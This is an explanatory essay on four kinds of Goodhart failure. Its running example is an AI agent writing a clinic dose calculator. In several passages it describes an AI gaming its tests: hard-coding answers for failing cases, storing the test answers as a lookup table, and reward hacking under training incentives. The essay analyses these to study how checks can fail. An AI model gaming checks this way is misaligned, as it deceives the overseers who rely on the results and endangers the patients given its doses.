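# The four kinds of Goodhart failure and which of them outcome checks can resist

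## Judging work by its results when you could not have done it yourself

People often have to accept or reject work that they could not have done themselves. A town may have to decide whether to accept a bridge from a contractor, or an office whether to use a program that none of its staff can read. One common way to decide is an *outcome check*, a verdict based only on what the finished work does or produces, not on how it was made. The town accepts the bridge if it holds under a test load, and the office accepts the program if it returns the right answers.

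Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard warning about such checks. It holds, roughly, that a measure loses its value once people start working to score well on it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the law covers at least four mechanisms. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

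### A clinic buys a dose calculator

Suppose the manager of a small clinic wants a program that calculates the dose of one drug, in milligrams, from a patient's weight, age and kidney function. The manager cannot program, so the manager gives the job to an AI agent, a language model that can write files and run programs on its own. The agent also gets forty test cases, each an invented patient with the right dose, which the clinic's pharmacist has worked out by hand. The agent can see these cases and try its program on them as it works. If the finished program gets all forty right, the manager accepts it and the staff begin to use it.

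In this example, the AI agent is the *producer*, which is the person, firm or AI system that does the work. The manager is the *checker*, who decides whether to accept it. The *goal*, G, is what the checker wants from the work, in this case a correct dose for every patient who comes in. Nobody can observe that on the day of delivery. The manager can only observe the share of test cases that the calculator gets right. This observable stand-in is the *measure*, M, which many writers call a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same situation in general terms. Their checker is a "regulator" who has a true goal but incomplete knowledge, and who therefore acts on the proxy alone and accepts whatever scores at or above some threshold, which for the manager is forty out of forty.

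With weight in whole kilograms from 40 to 120, age in whole years from 18 to 90, and five grades of kidney function, the goal covers 29,565 possible patients, and the measure tests forty of them, about one in 740. If the agent has put the right dosing formula into the program, the formula will also work for the other 29,525, and few wrong formulas would agree with the pharmacist on forty well-spread cases by accident. But a program that stores the forty answers and guesses for everyone else also scores forty out of forty, and the manager, who has only the score, cannot tell which program the agent has written.

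Clinicians already do something close to this. In *The VIBE-HI framework*, Alqheedan and Alzughaibi (2026) collect published cases of "vibe coding" in medicine, which means having a language model write software and using it without reading the code. One researcher built a protein analysis platform with four prompts, in under ten minutes and for less than two dollars. A group of ophthalmologists developed a planning tool for laser eye surgery, based on data from 1,268 eyes, entirely by conversation with a model. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi sort such tools into four risk tiers. The highest includes software that directly influences a treatment decision, where a clinician may act on the output without verifying it independently. They want engineers to write and validate the code in that tier, so by their rule the manager should not buy a dose calculator this way. They found no peer-reviewed report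 of harm from a vibe-coded clinical tool, but they think this is most likely because the practice is so new. Their framework has not yet been formally validated.

### Why results attract non-experts

Running a test takes much less skill than writing the program. The manager types in a patient's details and compares the calculator's dose with the correct one. The agent has to turn dosing rules into code and deal with units, rounding and missing entries, and anyone who wanted to check that code by reading it would need much of the same skill. Someone does have to know the correct doses, and in the clinic that is the pharmacist. But the pharmacist only needs to know what the calculator should produce, and may understand the code no better than the manager does.

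Aristotle makes this argument in the *Politics* (IntraText translation), where he defends the judgement of ordinary citizens by pointing to arts whose makers are not the best judges of their own products. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. These examples favour his argument because the guest tastes the food at once and the pilot has handled many rudders. A dose that is somewhat too high may do its damage slowly and look, to everyone present, like the course of the illness. The manager also has to decide before anyone has used the calculator on a patient, whereas Aristotle's judges can use the product first.

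Software is easier to judge by its results than most knowledge work is. *Vibe coding* (2025), a paper on programming through conversation with AI, notes that people can test code piece by piece, faulty code may stop with an error message, and a user can try the finished program. It contrasts this with a generated document, which someone may have to audit line by line.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of what practitioners write about their own habits, lists "run-and-see validation" among them, a shortcut in which people run the code and treat success as proof that it is correct. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting, in equal groups of non-developers, novices and professional developers. All three groups had similar views of the strengths and weaknesses of AI-generated code, but differed in how they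 handled them. Only non-developers reported never checking the code before use, while about 45% of the professionals said they always check it. The less experienced also relied more on prompting again when something went wrong, and had more trouble understanding the code.

These are self-reports, and they do not show how often the unchecked programs were wrong. They suggest that a general warning would add little, since the non-developers already know that the code may be faulty but lack a way to find the faults. Confidence is not a good substitute for checking. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite a 2023 experiment on programming tasks where security mattered, in which participants with an AI assistant left more weaknesses in their programs than the control group did, yet believed their own code was safer.

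### What Goodhart and Campbell observed

Goodhart's remark came out of British monetary policy. The authorities adopted a new approach in 1971, and in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his paper from the 1970s, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy". He explains what went wrong in a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they aimed at the quantity of money instead. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to choose the count that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property crash would have explained some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the counts that the banks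 had chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". By his own account, it was a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. That account seems fair, because the original law describes a tendency without explaining what causes it. The clinic manager therefore can't tell from the law alone whether the forty test cases are at risk, or from what.

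Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a related conclusion. As Manheim and Garrabrant quote him, the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to track. In Chicago, Campbell observed, people trusted the census and distrusted the vote totals, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, whereas nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote, so nobody had much reason to tamper with it.

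*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes Campbell's concern with people who exploit a metric from Goodhart's concern with an inference that fails when the rules change. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and it blurs that difference.

Both versions depend on *optimisation*, which here means any sustained effort to push a score up. If the pharmacist had tried the forty cases on existing dose calculators, written by programmers who had never heard of the clinic, most of those that passed would have passed because their formula was right, and the pass rate would have been a fair guide to quality. For a producer who works until all forty cases pass, the right formula is only one of several ways to get there, and the test's earlier record is no longer good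 evidence of which way the producer took. More effort makes this worse. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and they single out AI for that reason. An agent that can rewrite its program hundreds of times in an afternoon, and keep whichever version scores best, optimises against the forty cases far harder than a human contractor would.

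### Four failures and three stronger checks

In plain words, the four variants are these:

- Regressional Goodhart: whoever chooses a high score also chooses favourable error, so the score overstates the goal.
- Extremal Goodhart: very high scores can lie where the usual link between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal Goodhart: an action raises the measure by a route that does not raise the goal.
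- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with other aims uses its knowledge of the measure to serve them.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together, so one bad calculator may involve two or three of them. The list may also be incomplete. Garrabrant, who first proposed it, wrote of "(at least) four" mechanisms, and he kept the qualification in *New paper*, the announcement on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website.

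A checker who wants to keep judging by results can strengthen the check in three main ways. A *hidden test* is one that the producer cannot see while working. For example, the pharmacist could hold back twenty cases. *Random inspection* is close examination of items or moments chosen at random so that the producer cannot predict them, such as a few real doses that the pharmacist recalculates each week. *Wider metrics* measure other aspects of the work to cover more of the goal. The manager might also score how the calculator responds to an impossible weight or a missing age. Manheim discusses methods closely related to all three under the names secrecy, randomisation and diversification. Each has drawbacks. For instance, secrets leak, and people may resent random selection as unfair.

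### Catching bad work and preventing it

Whether an outcome check catches bad work is a separate question from whether it stops the producer from making it, though the two are easily confused.

Suppose the pharmacist tries the calculator on a 45 kg patient with failing kidneys, and the dose comes out at twice what it should be. The check has caught the fault but did nothing to prevent it, because the agent had finished before anyone ran the case. Now suppose a software firm wrote the calculator instead, knowing that an outside engineer would inspect a randomly chosen part of the code and that the clinic would cancel the contract over any trickery. The firm may well do honest work throughout, and the engineer may find nothing. Anyone who judged that inspection by the number of faults it found would call it a waste of money, even though it had deterred trickery.

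Deterrence requires more than detection does. The producer has to know beforehand that a check is coming, and has to lose something by failing it. A firm that hopes for next year's contract meets both conditions. An AI agent that writes one calculator and never works for the clinic again may meet neither, unless its developers feed such results back into its training. Deterrence also requires a choice that the check can influence. If the agent misreads a rounding rule, the prospect of inspection might make it more careful, but there is no scheme to discourage, so someone has to find the mistake.

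Manheim makes a version of the same distinction. Secrecy prevents or at least hinders manipulation, because participants cannot game a metric they do not know. A checker who chooses the metric only after the work is complete can punish attempts at gaming, or at least detect and ignore them. A clinic that buys one calculator needs to detect gaming before first use to protect its patients. Deterrence matters more to a hospital group that will order fifty programs from the same supplier.

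The manager could catch more honest mistakes by testing four hundred cases instead of forty. But if the agent can see all the cases, a program that merely stores the answers will still pass. If all the cases describe adults of ordinary weight, the manager learns nothing about the very heavy ones. And if the pharmacist's dosing table has an error in it, every case that draws on that line of the table repeats the error, and the calculator passes by reproducing it. Manheim makes the point with schools, where testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to prevent the metric from failing if the pupils cheat on tests. More testing helps against some failures but not others, and the manager cannot tell which without knowing how the score diverged from the goal.

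It is therefore more useful to ask the narrower question of which of the four failures hidden tests, random inspection and wider metrics can each counter. Some failures may not affect any result that the checker could observe in time. To catch those, someone would need *knowledge of production*, meaning knowledge of how the producer did the work. Reading a log of the agent's steps could be enough, or the checker might need to be able to write the calculator themselves. A clinic that needed that ability would have lost most of the advantage of judging by results.

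## Failures from selecting on an imperfect measure: regressional and extremal

An AI agent can write a hundred versions of the dose calculator almost as easily as one. Suppose the clinic manager asks for a hundred, runs them all on the pharmacist's test cases and keeps the one that scores highest. This is *selection*, which means choosing among existing candidates without changing them. Even if every version was an honest attempt, the winner may still work less well than its score suggests.

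*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017), the forum post that first set out the four variants, uses basketball to show two ways that selecting on an imperfect measure can fail. Height helps a player, so a coach who knows nothing else about the candidates does well to pick tall ones. But the best player in the example is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably play worse, which illustrates *regressional Goodhart*. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A coach who kept selecting for height until he reached Wadlow would run into *extremal Goodhart*, because the ordinary link between height and skill no longer exists at that height.

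### Regressional Goodhart: the winner was also lucky

Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant write the simplest case as M = G + E, where the error E is normally distributed. In the clinic, G is a program's true quality and M is its score. The two differ because any small set of test patients happens to suit some programs better than others.

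To see how large the effect is, suppose that quality G and error E are independent and have the same distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a program's score, G + E, is m, then the expected values of G and E must add up to m. They must also be equal, because G and E have identical distributions and enter the sum in the same way. The manager should therefore expect the program's quality to be m/2.

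Statisticians call this shrinkage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal variables, which is to multiply the score's distance above average by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)), where G is quality and E is error. If a longer test cut the variance of the error to a quarter of the variance in quality, the manager could keep 80% of that distance instead of half. The factor reaches 1 only when the error disappears, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects and say nobody can avoid it.

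Now take the best of a hundred programs. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, hence a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of a hundred draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the top score will be around 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Half of that, 1.77, is quality, and the other half is luck. The same arithmetic for other pool sizes gives:

| Candidates | Average top score | Average quality of the top scorer | Average quality of the best candidate |
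|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The manager usually misses the best program in the pool. As the pool grows, the score overstates the winner's quality by more, but the winner's quality also rises. Since expected quality is m/2, a program with a higher score always has higher expected quality, so a manager who sees only scores can't do better than picking the top one. Garrabrant also concludes that when regressional error is the only problem, you still want the option with the largest proxy value.

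Only the estimate is wrong, but that can still cause harm. Suppose a calculator program is safe to use if its quality is at least 2. A program that scores 3.55 seems well above that threshold, but its expected quality is 1.77, give or take 0.71, and its chance of meeting the threshold is about 37%. The manager should probably not use the program, even though it was the right one to pick.

The ranking is reliable only if all the scores contain the same kind of error. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, if a test inflates every program's score by the same amount, the scores are all wrong but the ranking is still correct. But a program that passed five cases out of five has not been shown to be better than one that passed 97% of four hundred, because a score based on five cases is less certain.

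*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives a case where correcting for error improves the choice too. Quality has a variance of 1, and each score is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A naive manager with a hundred candidates would pick from the half or so whose scores are too high. Someone who knew how the error worked could tell its direction from each score, correct for it, and choose from all hundred. This is a Bayes estimate, which combines the score with prior knowledge of how quality and error are distributed. Demski and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat for this reason, but they add that such estimates are often impossible to compute and deserve trust only if the prior knowledge is right. The clinic manager lacks that prior knowledge, having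 a hundred scores but no idea how much of the spread between them is luck.

### Extremal Goodhart: the top scores are a different kind of thing

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms, according to why the usual link between measure and goal fails at the top.

In *model insufficiency*, the measure relies on a simplified relationship that is roughly right in the range where someone observed it. Suppose the manager looks at ten calculators and notices that the careful ones show more warnings about odd entries. The manager then asks for a thousand calculators and picks the one with the most warnings. It warns about every entry, so the nurses click through the warnings without reading them. Safety rises and then falls as warnings increase, but the ten ordinary calculators covered only the rising part of the curve. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to fitting a simple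 polynomial where the higher-order terms are too small to notice, and then selecting for the region where those terms dominate.

In a *change of regime*, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes beyond some point. Their model is G = M + x for scores up to a threshold a, and G = M + y above it. For example, an instrument might read wind speeds correctly up to its design limit and too low beyond it. Someone who learned from moderate winds how much damage to expect at a given reading would then badly underestimate the damage in a storm.

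A pool of programs can contain such a threshold even if nobody put one there. Suppose the right dose of the drug is hard to predict. Programs that do predict it get 60% of patients right on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and a test of about 270 cases adds a chance error of about 3 points to each score. Among these programs, score and quality have a correlation of 0.89. But one candidate in a thousand is a lookup table, which only returns stored answers to the test cases. It scores 100% and is useless for real patients. None of the predicting programs scores close to 100%, so a lookup table is selected whenever the pool contains one.

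The chance that at least one of n candidates is a lookup table is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Combined with the shrinkage rule for the honest programs, this gives:

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is a lookup table | Average score of the winner | Patients the winner doses correctly, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 71% | 68% |
| 100 | 10% | 79% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 93% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 99% | almost 100% | under 1% |

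On average, the manager does best with a pool of about thirty programs, where the winner gets 69% of patients right. In larger pools the winner's score keeps rising but its quality falls, and with 5,000 candidates the search usually selects a lookup table. The manager would be unlikely to notice this risk from an ordinary sample. Nine times out of ten, a hundred randomly chosen programs would include no lookup table, and their scores would track their quality very well.

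Nobody in this example cheats, and no program learns from its score. Wahi makes the same point about *best-of-n*, a common method in which a language model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. Best-of-n can only return an answer the model would have written anyway. Its chance of returning a rare answer that exploits a flaw in the scoring depends on how often the model writes such answers and on the size of n.

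Garrabrant gives a more abstract example of the same failure. Suppose the proxy and the goal are correlated and normally distributed, but no point can lie beyond a fixed distance from the centre. Mild selection for the proxy finds points that are good on both. Very strong selection finds the point on the edge where all of that distance is in the proxy's direction, and the goal is only average there. A programmer who spends all of a fixed number of hours on what the test measures gets a similar result.

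### When large errors are common

Regressional failure looks mild under a normal distribution because large errors are extremely rare. An error more than four standard deviations above average occurs about once in 32,000 draws. Many real quantities, including financial returns, have *heavy tails*, meaning extreme values are far more frequent than under a normal distribution. In a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor, such as sixteen.

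El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, used the same model, in which the measure is the goal plus an independent error, to study whether measure and goal still correlate among the top-scoring candidates. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, that correlation shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly, and the expected goal continues to rise. They call this a very weak Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law and has a thicker tail than the goal, the correlation at the top becomes negative.

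A small example shows how a negative correlation can arise even when the error is independent of quality. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and only programs that score 10 or more are selected. A worthless program needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and a perfect one needs at least 9. Under a power law, errors that exceed a large value x overshoot it by an average amount proportional to x, which is a third of x with the factor of sixteen. The worthless programs that pass therefore score 13.3 on average, and the perfect ones 13.0. Among the selected programs, a higher score is a sign of lower quality. In this setting, where quality is bounded, raising the threshold further eventually brings expected quality back to that of a program picked at random.

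If both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the top scores are an excellent guide, since a very high score most likely belongs to a very good candidate. Even when the error has the thicker tail, it may matter only under extreme selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computed examples, the correlation turned negative only around the top one in four million. Their cautious rule for heavy-tailed errors is far stricter. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more sharply than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

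*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves closely related results for a checker who accepts anything above a threshold. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, raising the threshold without limit leaves the accepted candidates no better than average. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper bound, the expected quality of the accepted candidates grows without limit. The paper also examines two reward models, which are language models trained to predict human ratings, and finds that their scores look mostly light-tailed.

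That should be reassuring, but Gao and colleagues found that selecting hard on reward models does lower true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and quality are not independent in practice. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. Programs within one standard deviation of average are scored with an error whose standard deviation is 2, and all others are scored exactly. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tail is light. But a score above 5 requires either a middling program with a large error, which happens about once in 190 draws, or a program whose quality is above 5, which happens about once in 3.5 million. Almost all programs that score above 5 are therefore middling.

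In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the general theory's assumption that goal and error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, dependence between them does not change the basic result that the correlation between measure and goal fades at the top but the goal still rises. They call this benign. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum.

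These theorems describe what happens as selection becomes arbitrarily strong, and a manager choosing among a few hundred programs is far from that limit. They still show that the correlation in an ordinary sample is weak evidence of how well the measure tracks the goal at the top of the list. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommendation system in which the measure underestimates how far users' tastes drift towards what they have been shown. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version available scored 56,539.

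### Telling the two apart

If a score's only flaw is normal, independent error, then true quality must rise whenever the score rises. Gao and colleagues used this to interpret an experiment in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, because human ratings are expensive. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the gold model, had a language model write up to 60,000 answers to a prompt, and checked the gold score of the answer that a small model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, this gold score first rose and then fell. Normal regressional error cannot produce a fall, so either the error had some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work. Gao and colleagues think the cause was mostly extremal Goodhart.

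Their formula for the gold score is d(α − βd), where d measures the strength of selection and is about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. α is smaller than the slope of the small model's own score, and they attribute this gap to regressional failure. They attribute the β term, which eventually pulls the curve down, mostly to extremal failure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for standard best-of-n selection on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and proposes a more pessimistic selection rule whose accuracy kept improving as n grew.

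The clinic manager could run a small version of this test by taking the winners from several pools of ten, several of a hundred and several of a thousand, and having the pharmacist try each on new patients. If the winners from larger pools are better, though by less than their scores suggest, the error is regressional and the manager can keep selecting. If the winners from larger pools are worse, something other than regressional error is at work, and more selection will do more harm.

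The test can't detect failures that appear only in pools larger than the largest one the manager tries. Demski and Garrabrant stress that extremal failure often gives little or no warning, because weak selection may never reach the region where the proxy fails. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible curves for quality, including one that declines from the start and one that declines first and improves later, so comparing only two pool sizes can mislead in either direction.

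### Is regressional error Goodhart's law at all?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, argues that the regressional case is not a Goodhart failure. Goodhart described a regularity that collapses under pressure, and in the regressional case the regularity holds. A seven-foot player is still better on average than one who is 6 feet 3, and height predicts ability as well among the tall as among everyone else. In the clinic example, too, an extra point of score is worth half a point of quality both at the top of the list and in the middle. On this view, "regressional Goodhart" only restates the obvious fact that nobody can perfectly optimise what they cannot perfectly measure. The reply would rather reserve the name for failures beyond that unavoidable loss, though it accepts that people may underestimate the loss even when the correlation is high. Manheim answered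 in the comments that his later work either admits such points or addresses them.

The objection is right as a reading of Goodhart, and Garrabrant's own post does not really contradict it. He calls regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four kinds and names the adversarial kind as the main mechanism behind the original law. But a checker who drops the regressional category misses a real mistake. The score misled the manager who used the calculator because 3.55 was well above 2, and it would have done so in the same way even if the producer had been perfectly honest.

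### A second measure, or a less extreme choice

To correct the estimate, Garrabrant suggests a second proxy whose error is independent of the first's. The manager picks the winner on the first test, then uses the second to estimate its quality. The winner's luck on the first set of patients does not carry over to a fresh set, so the second score will average 1.77, where the first was 3.55. The manager does not need to know any variances. The second score can also catch lookup tables if the agent has not stored the new cases, which is the idea behind hidden tests.

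For extremal Goodhart, Garrabrant recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it belongs to a drastically different domain. *Quantilisation* makes this precise. The checker picks at random from the top fraction f of the pool instead of taking the top scorer. With 5,000 candidates and f at one tenth, the manager picks from 500 programs, about five of which are lookup tables. The chance of picking a lookup table falls from 99% to 1%, and the chosen program gets about 69% of patients right on average.

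Demski and Garrabrant explain why this is safe even when no one knows which programs are bad. Suppose scores overstate quality by at most c on average across the pool. In the worst case, all of that overstatement is in the top fraction f, so a random pick from there is overstated by at most c/f on average. In the example, one program in a thousand is a lookup table whose score is off by 100 points, so the lookup tables add 0.1 points to the average error. Picking from the top tenth limits their contribution to 1 point, but picking from the top thousandth allows the full 100, which is no protection.

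*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some formal support for stopping short. It proves what it calls Goldilocks' law: however little information about the true goal goes into a proxy, some proxy exists that yields an improvement when the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, although a sufficiently capable agent maximising it would cause a catastrophe. The result does not establish where a checker should stop, and neither does quantilisation. Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted pool comes from and how to estimate c. They also warn that tightening f seems to improve results until, possibly quite suddenly, it fails. Going from the top tenth to the top twentieth would make the clinic's calculator slightly better, but going to the top thousandth would leave almost nothing but lookup tables.

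To set f sensibly, the manager has to know roughly how common lookup tables are in the pool. The first test cannot show this, so someone would have to try a large sample of the programs on new patients or read their code. Even then, the figure of one in a thousand would stop being accurate once the agent noticed which programs win and began writing programs to score well.

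## Failures from acting on the measure: causal and adversarial

A manager who only chooses among finished calculators does not change them. Most producers, however, see the score, change the work and check the score again. Changing something to affect its score is an *intervention*. *Causal Goodhart* occurs when an intervention raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal.

### Three places to intervene

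Manheim and Garrabrant diagram three versions of causal failure, with arrows from causes to effects. They use the term only for acts by the regulator, their word for the checker. So in the clinic example, the manager is the one who acts, and everyone involved is assumed to be honest.

In a *shared cause* intervention, the regulator acts on a factor X that affects both the metric and the goal. In the clinic, X could be how carefully a program converts units and rounds, which affects both its test score and its doses for real patients. The manager supplies a well-tested component for converting and rounding, and every program improves. But the score had been informative because careful programs scored higher than careless ones. Once all programs are equally careful, the remaining differences in score have other causes.

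Suppose that score and quality each equal X plus a separate error, and that X and both errors are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.5, and the top scorer among a hundred programs again has an average score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77. If the new component fixes X at 2 for every program, the correlation drops to zero. The top score rises to 4.51 on average, but the winner's expected quality is 2, the same as any other program's, so the score no longer helps anyone choose. The clinic is still better off than before. Manheim and Garrabrant also stress that the overall outcome need not be worse, although further selection on the metric can be counterproductive.

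In an *intermediary* intervention, the goal affects X, which affects the metric. A program with the right formula gives the right answers for the test patients, and those answers produce the score. Suppose the calculator gets 37 of the 40 cases right, and the manager asks the agent to fix the three that failed. The agent adds three lines that return the correct dose for those patients. The score rises to 40, but the formula has not changed. If it was wrong for 3 patients in 40, it was wrong for about 2,200 of the 29,565 possible patients, and the repair corrects the dose for only three of them.

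In *metric manipulation*, someone sets the metric directly and changes nothing else. The manager decides that the three failing patients are unrealistic and deletes them, so the calculator now passes all 37 remaining cases. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades. The pupils learn nothing, and the grades become a worse guide to what they know.

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim says causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the causal structure. For example, a government that kills birds because they eat crops may overlook that the birds also eat other pests. Someone who misunderstands why a metric tracks a goal, but only selects on it, gets a regressional or extremal failure instead. Manheim says causal Goodhart always involves a mistake of understanding, whereas the joint paper says no misunderstanding is needed. Wind turbines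 slow the wind, so building many of them invalidates the wind measurements that justified the site, even if the builder understood the measurements perfectly. The two statements are compatible if the builder's mistake is to forget the turbines' effect on the wind.

Causal failure also needs little optimisation. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, another of Manheim's posts, contrasts it with failures that come from pushing a measure far beyond the explored range. The manager broke the link between score and formula with a single request. Demski and Garrabrant rank the four kinds by how much optimisation each tends to require, and they put causal failure second, after regressional and before extremal and adversarial.

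### Choosing instead of acting

*Goodhart Taxonomy* says you can recognise causal Goodhart because it disappears when you only select cases where the proxy is already high, without acting to raise it. In Garrabrant's example, someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players tend to be tall and starts practising basketball. Practice won't make them taller, though a coach who picks good players will get a tall team.

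He adds that choosing among algorithms by their results on test inputs cannot cause this failure, since the choice does not affect how well an algorithm performs. This reasoning applies to the manager who picks one of a hundred finished calculators, but not to an agent that can see the forty cases as it works.

The clinic could turn this into an experiment. One group of agents would write calculators without seeing any test cases, while a second group would see the forty cases and keep working until their calculators passed all of them. The pharmacist would then take only the calculators from each group that scored forty out of forty and try them on new patients. If the second group's calculators did worse, something those agents did to raise the score must have weakened its link to quality. The pharmacist still couldn't tell from this whether they had patched the program in good faith or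 tried to fool the manager.

In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, because most AI did not act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem. A coding agent that can edit files and rerun tests acts in that kind of environment.

### When someone else knows how you will choose

In Garrabrant's model of *adversarial Goodhart*, the checker and the agent have different goals and compete for the same resources. If the agent knows which proxy the checker optimises, it has an incentive to make high proxy values coincide with what the agent wants. For instance, players who hope to join a professional basketball team might lie about their height.

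Manheim and Garrabrant divide this category by whether the regulator has given the agent an incentive. If it has not, they call the failure *adversarial misalignment*, in which the agent applies its own selection, knowing that the regulator will later select on the metric. In their model of Campbell's law, the agent need not falsify anything. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus another factor, M_R = G_R + X, and the agent selects on the product of its own goal and that factor, M_A = G_A · X.

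Suppose a supplier of dose calculators also makes the drug. Some of its programs round doses up and others round down, always within the tolerance the pharmacist allows. The supplier wants to sell more of the drug, so G_A is +1 for programs that round up and −1 for those that round down. Luck on the forty test cases, X, and quality, G_R, are also each +1 or −1. The three variables are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The supplier knows the test cases and has tried its programs on thousands of other patients, so it can tell which scores are lucky. It removes every program for which G_A · X is negative, leaving lucky programs that round up and unlucky ones that round down.

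Half of the remaining programs still round up, so an inspector who looked through the catalogue would notice nothing odd. But the manager accepts only programs with the top score, 2, which requires both quality and luck. Every lucky program left in the catalogue rounds up, so the manager accepts only programs that round up, as the supplier intended. Without the supplier's filter, only half of the accepted programs would have rounded up.

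*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) calls the same model "optimization theft" and describes the agent's choice of metric as parasitic, because that choice is useless without the victim's later selection. The agent's goal and metric have zero correlation over the full set of states only if X averages zero, as luck does here, although the joint paper claims the correlation is zero whatever the average of X.

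The failure still occurs even though the manager only chooses among finished programs, so Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart will not detect it. Manheim gives a real-world example from electricity markets, some of which set prices with a program whose criteria are known. A company that owns power plants can plan its maintenance so that the program sets prices in its favour, as Enron legally did.

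### Paying for the score

Manheim and Garrabrant's other branch begins with an incentive. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. India ended up with more cobras than before. The paper writes the incentive as

G_AR = G_A0 + M_R

where G_A0 is the agent's goal before the regulator intervenes, M_R is the regulator's metric, and G_AR is the agent's goal afterwards.

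In a *normal cobra effect*, the agent finds and acts on another cause of the metric, such as breeding, that the regulator had not noticed or had assumed to be constant. The agent can use any of the three causal interventions. In a *non-causal cobra effect*, the agent applies only selection pressure, which makes a regressional or extremal failure worse. For example, an agent might write five thousand calculators and hand over the top scorer because the clinic pays for the score.

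Rewarding an AI system for passing tests fits the formula closely. Suppose an agent's old goal is only to save effort. Writing the correct dosing formula takes 10 units of effort, storing the forty answers takes 1, and doing nothing takes 0. The developer then adds a reward worth 1 unit of effort for each passed case. The correct formula is now worth 40 − 10 = 30 to the agent and the stored answers are worth 40 − 1 = 39, so it stores the answers. A reward ten times as large leaves the order unchanged, at 390 against 399. The regulator's goal isn't part of the calculation, so the reward makes the agent produce something that passes, and the old goal determines how it does so. If the agent's old goals had also included a working calculator, valued at 15 units, it would have chosen the correct formula, at 45 against 39.

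The formula simplifies how training works. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward and need not give a model anything like a wish to pass tests, though the resulting behaviour can still match what the formula predicts. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well on the measure without doing what its developers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a typical course in which high reward goes with real quality early in training, but models can then learn to look good under evaluation without meeting the real objective.

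### Three producers of the same fault

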